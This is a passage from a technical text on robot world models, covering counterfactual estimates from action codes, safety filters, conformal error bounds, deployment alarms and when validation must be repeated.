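The correction has disappeared, so the estimate for code 4 is 15 cm, as if there had been no weight. An engineer might conclude that the robot chose too small a lift, when the lift was right and the weight was the problem. Buesing and colleagues warn about this kind of misattribution, which is closely related to the problem of codes that record luck. A lower training loss can make it worse, because a code that helps reproduce the outcome more exactly leaves less of the disturbance to carry over. A small set of discrete codes may preserve more of the disturbance, if the 8 cm rise still gets code 2.

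The remedy is to use the code that the planner sent, as in the written specification. The forward model then predicts a rise of 10 cm, the observed rise is 8 cm, and the 2 cm difference is still available for estimating what another action would have done. A code from an adapter also works if the adapter receives only the command and earlier frames. In either case, the forward model's average predictions need to be checked against randomized trials, because the model may have learned from codes that contained disturbances.

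Researchers can test for the problem by hiding different weights in the gripper, issuing the same command each time, and running the recordings through the inverse model. If the inferred code changes with the weight, it contains part of the disturbance. The experiments in *Counterfactual World Models* all used recorded commands, so they are not evidence that the rule works with inferred codes.

### Which answers are defensible

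Many questions asked in hindsight can be answered without a counterfactual. For example, average success rates from randomized trials are enough to decide which code to use next time in similar states. A claim about what another action would have done in one past event also needs evidence of how the two actions' outcomes are related.

| Question | Evidence | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Which code works better in states like this one? | Randomized trials of both codes | Both success rates |
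| How far would code 4 have raised the arm in that attempt? | The code sent, and paired trials or good reason to think that the disturbance adds its own force | The corrected estimate, with the error found in paired trials |
| What should the robot try next, given what just happened? | Evidence that the disturbance lasts | The corrected plan, and its real result |
| Would code 3 have held the cup that code 5 dropped? | Success rates for both codes | A range |
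| What would a person in an unlabelled video have achieved with another action? | Usually neither a recorded action nor a way to repeat the event | No estimate |

A paired trial tests two codes under the same disturbance. For the arm, an engineer can leave the hidden weight in the gripper, return the arm to its starting position and set the other code. Repeating this with many different weights gives a direct estimate of the interaction ratio. With the dropped cup, the engineer can try code 3 on the same cup, but the result shows what code 3 would have done originally only if the grease is still there and the fall did no damage. The engineer can't repeat a gust of wind outside a simulator, and a simulator is reliable only if its physics is right.

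Without paired trials, success rates can still limit the possible answers. Suppose code 5 holds 60% of cups like this one and code 3 holds 90%. Out of 100 such cups, code 5 would drop 40 and code 3 would drop 10. Even if all 10 were among the 40, code 3 would have held the other 30. The chance that it would have held the dropped cup is therefore between 75% and 100%. But if both codes hold 80% of cups, the range is 0% to 100%, so the success rates don't narrow the answer. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* recommends reporting bounds or uncertainty in such cases, or showing how the answer depends on the assumed causes, instead of presenting one confident imagined outcome.

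Sometimes a range of outcomes is enough to tell whether another action would have worked. Code 4 would have raised the arm by 12 cm if the motor was worn and by 13 cm if there was a hidden weight. Either way, the arm would have cleared a shelf 11 cm high, but if the shelf was 12.5 cm high, the engineer has to inspect the motor before saying whether code 4 would have worked.

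## Safety limits and monitoring during use

Laboratory tests can check a code in only some states and compare only some plans with real outcomes, but a planner in use will search beyond those states and plans. Some safety limits restrict that search, while others override the resulting commands or stop the planner once its predictions begin to fail. Most of these limits rely on learned models, often the planner's own, so they can have the same errors.

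### Keeping the search close to the data

One limit is to let the planner consider only actions that demonstrators might have taken in the same situation. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) builds this limit into the search. Its model learns to predict the effects of commands and to imitate the commands in its data. To plan, the model generates many short command sequences by imitation, predicts where each one leads, and repeats both steps from the predicted states until the plans are long enough. The planner then adjusts each plan by gradient descent to bring its predicted end state closer to the goal, with a small penalty for large changes to the generated commands.

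Across ten simulated tasks, this planner reached the goal 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel with a cross-entropy search. Much of the gain may come from imitation, since the imitating part alone succeeded 86.7% of the time on four tasks. Fu and colleagues did not measure safety, and their physical robot trials used imitation without planning.

If the planner picked one of $N$ proposals unchanged, it would come with a simple guarantee. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the proposals are dangerous. The chance that the planner picks a dangerous one is then at most

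$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.1\%$, this rises from 1% for 10 proposals to 63% for 1,000, so more search weakens the protection. Adjusting the plans afterwards removes the guarantee, because an adjusted plan is no longer one of the proposals.

This limit does not rule out familiar actions that are bad. The weak grip was common in the operators' logs, so a planner could still choose it for a heavy object. Fu and colleagues have not yet tested their model on unfamiliar objects, camera viewpoints and contacts, and they say that physical deployment requires independent safety mechanisms.

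The planner also needs to sample learned codes that the inverse model might assign to real transitions. Garrido and colleagues found that randomly drawn codes were more like those inferred from natural video when training limited the codes' capacity more tightly. With looser limits, a random draw may produce a code that no real transition would receive. A policy trained on inferred codes is probably a better source. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), whose model is also named LeWAM, searches over the random noise from which the model generates actions.

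### Penalizing disagreement

A planner can also lower a plan's score when separately trained forward models disagree about the plan's outcome, as Lu and colleagues' planner did. The models tend to disagree where they had little training data, but the penalty is not applied when they all make the same error.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a further problem with long plans. The study tested the type of world model used in the reinforcement learning system Dreamer on four simulated control tasks. Five extra networks each predicted the next encoded state, and their disagreement served as the warning signal. When a 50-step prediction began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the predicted body positions drifted further from those in the simulator.

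The predictions seemed to drift towards states that were common in training, regardless of what the robot would actually have done. Those states often had high rewards, so the model also predicted too much reward. During planning, disagreement might therefore rise briefly as the robot trips, then fall as the model predicts normal running. Scoring a plan by its highest disagreement at any step would preserve that warning, but it wouldn't help when the plan starts in a familiar state, because disagreement stayed low in those cases while the error grew.

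### Checking a prediction with an inverse model

*World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a forward model's errors by checking whether a predicted state is plausible and whether the given action could have led to it, without relying on the model's own uncertainty. A generator trained on unlabelled video proposes several plausible future states. An inverse model, which uses only a few features of the scene, infers an action that would lead to each one. The forward model then predicts the result of each action, and the distance between the proposed and predicted states is used to estimate the forward model's error.

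Inferring a command can be much easier than predicting a whole scene. Liu and colleagues prove this for a linear model with Gaussian noise. Let $d_s$ be the number of variables in the scene, $d_a$ the number in a command, $d_z$ the number that the inverse model needs from each state, and $n$ the number of labelled transitions. The forward model's expected error is larger than the inverse model's by a factor of at least

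$$\frac{d_s + d_a}{2d_z}\cdot\frac{d_s}{d_a}\cdot\left(\frac{\sigma_s}{\lambda\sigma_a}\right)^2\cdot\frac{n - 2d_z - 1}{n - d_s - d_a - 1}$$

Here $\sigma_s$ measures randomness in the scene, $\sigma_a$ measures ambiguity in recovering the command, and $\lambda$ converts errors in the command into errors in the state. With 100 scene variables, 5 command variables, 10 relevant features, 200 transitions and $\sigma_s = \lambda\sigma_a$, the factor is about 200.

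The check is used to choose training data rather than to block plans. The robot carries out the command with the largest estimated error, and the model learns from the result. Across nine simulated tasks, this made data collection about twice as efficient and improved the policies trained with the model by over 22%.

A planner could use a similar check to reject a plan if the predicted transition looks like "push" when the decoder would issue "lift". However, Liu and colleagues warn that an inverse model becomes unreliable when the forward model predicts a state unlike any real one, so their method starts from proposed states instead. The check would also miss predictions that ignore chance. An arm makes much the same movement whether the cup stays in the gripper or slips, so an inverse model that relies mainly on the arm's movement would accept a prediction that success is certain.

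### Filters that override commands

A safety filter sits between the planner and the motors. It lets a command through if the robot could still avoid failure afterwards, and otherwise substitutes a fallback command. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that uses a world model's encoded states to handle failures that are hard to describe in equations.

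A classifier first gives each encoded state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is a failure. The filter then needs a value for each state:

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z'_a)\big\}$$

where $z'_a$ is the state that the world model predicts after command $a$. The value is the worst margin that the robot would meet if it acted as safely as possible from now on. For example, suppose a cup is sliding 5 cm from the edge of a table and would slide another 8 cm even if the arm braked at once. Its margin is still +5 cm, but its value is −3 cm, so the filter should have intervened earlier.

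If the classifier, world model and values were all exact, the fallback could keep the robot safe starting from any state with a positive value. But all three are learned, and so is the fallback, which is trained inside the world model.

A world model can predict a safe outcome for a failure missing from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used a world model to predict a simulated car driving into a forbidden region that it had never entered in training, and the predicted car jumped to a safe place. Their filter, UNISafe, therefore treats a predicted transition as a failure if an ensemble disagrees about it too much. In a test with no failures in the training data, the resulting safety values identified 95% of unsafe states. Raising the disagreement threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

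They also tested a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, using 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish | Share of actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it intervened often, and one run in five still failed. In a Jenga test on a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 command sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter for known failures.

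Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold by *conformal prediction*, a method that turns errors on held-out data into a bound for new data of the same kind. Their guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but does not cover the share of unfamiliar dangers the filter will catch. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates for missed dangers instead, using recorded spills. With 99 spills, for instance, an engineer could sort their predicted spill probabilities and set the threshold at the fifth lowest. The filter would then miss at most 5% of new spills of the same kind, but the 99 spills would have to be collected first.

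### When the ensemble is confidently wrong

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested these filters on a simulated car that entered a slippery patch and began moving 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's ensemble barely reacted, and the car crashed. However, the observed images no longer matched the predicted ones, which did show that something was wrong.

After each step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted encoding and the encoding of the new picture. It uses recent distances to draw a ball around the next prediction, then applies the lowest value in the ball. If the predictions have been accurate, the ball is small and the filter rarely intervenes.

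The filter caps the ball's radius so that the filter doesn't react to states that could never occur. The radius starts at this cap because there are no past errors yet. After that, the filter sets the radius from a percentile of past errors, starting at the 80th in the arm experiments. The percentile rises by 4 points each time an error exceeds the radius and falls by 1 point each time it doesn't. These changes balance when 20% of errors exceed the radius. With the settings used for the simulated arm, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most 47% of steps over 100 steps, or 32% over 1,000. This limit is loose, and it applies to prediction errors, not accidents.

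In hardware tests of the UNISafe filter, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a miss counted as a failure. The researchers ran 480 replays with four filters. When the world model received delayed images, UNISafe rescued twice as many failing throws as the next-best filter. It also did well when someone suddenly jerked the tomato out.

Cao and Bansal note that their method is reactive and doesn't formally guarantee safety. It can respond to a slippery floor before a crash, but not if the first wrong prediction is the accident.

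### Planning with a measured error bound

The planner can allow for the model's errors while it builds a plan, instead of filtering the plan afterward. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) measures one-step prediction errors on held-out transitions and uses conformal prediction to choose an error bound. If a plan has $T$ steps and an allowed failure probability of $\delta$, each step is allowed $\delta/T$. For 20 steps and 5%, that is 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 held-out transitions. With exactly 399, the bound is the largest error among them.

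The planner then works out how far these errors could push the robot off course, allowing for corrections along the way. This gives a tube of possible states around the plan. The whole tube must satisfy the safety constraint and stay within the region that the calibration data cover. The table shows how often each method kept to the constraint in simulation:

| Constraint | With error bounds | Constrained planner without tubes | Reachability filter |
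|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a joint within set angles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 25–31% | 0% |
| Keep a rope away from an obstacle | 100% | 69–78% | 37% |

The extra caution lowered the success rate in the rope task, where the planner reached the goal 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the reachability filter. Each task had only 35 test conditions, so even a method with no failures in testing could have a true failure rate of about 8%. The experiments on a real rope did not include the safety constraint.

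The theorem assumes that errors during use are *exchangeable* with the calibration errors, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. The optimizer's curse can break this assumption, because the planner may favor plans whose errors exceed the bound. Calibration data should therefore include plans that the planner chose. Changing the planner's constraints changes which plans it chooses, so the laboratory has to recheck the bound after each change.

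*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar bound to make a constraint stricter. If a cup must stay 5 cm from the edge and the prediction may be off by 2 cm, the plan must keep it 7 cm away. A single bound for all situations is easy to use but can make the constraint stricter than necessary. It also gives the planner no reason to prefer places where the model is more accurate, as *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) points out. That paper instead calibrates the error using what the robot sees.

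### Limiting outcomes and commands instead of codes

A code that was safe in trials can be dangerous from a different starting position, so forbidding the codes known to be dangerous is not enough. Suppose code 7 opens the gripper in mid-air and drops the cup, so an engineer removes it from the search. Code 2 stays in the search because it passed its trials. It lowers the arm by 10 cm and then opens the gripper, and every trial began with the cup 10 cm above the table, so the cup always landed gently. If the cup starts higher, code 2 will also drop it in mid-air.

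Now the cup is 40 cm above the table, and the goal picture shows it on the table. The world model learned code 2 from gentle landings and predicts another gentle landing. The planner sets code 2, the arm descends to 30 cm, and the gripper opens. The cup falls as it would have with code 7, even though the planner followed the rule.

A better rule than forbidding code 7 would be that the gripper must not open while it holds a cup more than 1 cm above a surface. The controller can enforce this by checking any command to open the gripper against a height sensor, whichever code led to the command. The rule would still work after retraining, which may change what code 7 means. With vector codes, forbidding a region is even weaker than forbidding a single code, because a lookup decoder may return the same command for a code just outside the region. The gripper rule also covers the robot's current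 plan, which a limit on the probability that switching plans does harm would exempt.

Sensors can detect some outcomes only after the damage has begun. A cup takes about a quarter of a second to fall 30 cm, which is fewer than four steps for a controller that runs 15 times a second. The rule therefore has to restrict the command that comes before the harm, using sensor measurements available at the time of the command. Where that isn't possible, the robot needs a safety margin based on the measured prediction error.

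Safety filters over encoded pictures fall between the two approaches. Their classifiers learn from real failures, and *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a constraint with a picture of the outcome to avoid. But a picture of a cup may not show that the coffee in it is scalding. It is still worthwhile to forbid codes that failed their trials, as long as this isn't the only protection.

### Setting an alarm

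The robot can use every action during use to test the world model. It can store the predicted outcome before acting, measure the real outcome afterwards, and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. The comparison should use the code that the planner sent, not one inferred afterwards.

Suppose the laboratory has 199 validation lifts with code 5 and sorts them by the error in the predicted height of the cup. The 198th smallest error is 1.8 cm. If conditions stay the same, a new lift has a 1% chance of an error above 1.8 cm, so this is a reasonable alarm threshold. A robot that lifts 500 cups a day will have about five false alarms daily.

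One alarm could make the robot put the cup down and ask for a check, and three alarms in a block of 50 lifts could stop the planner altogether. If conditions haven't changed, a block has a 1.4% chance of reaching three alarms, so a false stop happens about once a week. If worn gripper pads raise the share of large errors to 10%, a block has an 89% chance of triggering the stop.

Checking a predicted probability requires counting outcomes over many lifts. If the model predicts that code 5 holds the cup 95% of the time, one slip is consistent with the prediction, but seven or more slips in 50 lifts would happen only about 1% of the time if the prediction were correct. Light and heavy cups need separate counts, as in the validation trials.

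After an alarm, control should pass to a simple fallback that the laboratory has tested and that doesn't depend on the world model, such as a scripted routine that lowers the cup slowly and releases it on contact. Freezing in place may not be safe if the cup is slipping or a person's hand is under the arm. The laboratory should test the fallback from the states in which alarms occur, not just from the usual starting position. It must also decide how normal work resumes. In Cao and Bansal's simulated arm task, some runs never finished because the ordinary policy had not learned to continue after an intervention.

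### What voids the validation

An alarm may come too late if someone has knowingly changed the system. Some changes should stop the planner until the laboratory has repeated the relevant tests:

| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained decoder | Measured effects of the codes | Randomized trials of each code |
| Moved or replaced camera | Encoded states, error bounds and any codes from an adapter | Still-frame and null-action tests, calibration, and a sample of robot trials |
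| New robot or gripper | Effects of the commands | All robot trials, including those of the fallback |
| New task | Results for the plans chosen so far | Plan comparisons for the new goals, and trials of codes the old plans didn't use |
| Retrained world model | Predictions and alarm thresholds, and perhaps the meanings of the codes | Prediction tests and trials of newly chosen plans |

Retraining doesn't always require repeating every trial. If only the forward model has changed, the laboratory can run it on the stored starting pictures and compare its predictions with the outcomes already measured. The robot still has to carry out the plans the planner chooses with the new model, because the old trials may not include them. It also has to carry out the newly chosen plans if the planner's search is made larger.

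### Judging a simulation for a stated use

Engineers in other fields have rules for deciding when a simulation is good enough to support a decision. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) came partly from the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It distinguishes the *intended* use, which developers write down at the start, from the *permissible* uses, which the finished model's tests and limits allow. Anyone who wants to use the model must record the *proposed* use and compare it with the permissible ones.

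The cup-lifting robot might be used to choose codes for lifting empty cups of 150 to 300 grams. The acceptance criterion was an error of at most 5 percentage points for light and heavy cups separately. In the example trials, the prediction for light cups met this criterion, but the prediction for heavy cups was off by more than 8 points. The permissible use would therefore cover only light, empty cups. A proposal to lift full cups would fall outside it, however well the robot had done with empty ones.

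NASA also requires developers to state in advance which changes to the real system would make the model obsolete, and to report an uncertainty estimate with the results or state that they have none. A risk assessment must cover significant differences from earlier releases. The standard does not set a minimum level of credibility, so the people responsible for the robot would still have to decide how many broken cups are acceptable. NASA's (2025) draft revision of the accompanying handbook adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

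NASA requires a warning on a model's results if the model was used outside its permissible uses or the conditions of its validation. The warning must state which limit was exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences. This works when an engineer reads the results before making a decision, but a planner may query its world model thousands of times before each movement, with nobody reading the results. A planner therefore needs a software check that rejects any plan outside the model's limits, such as one involving a cup heavier than those used in validation.
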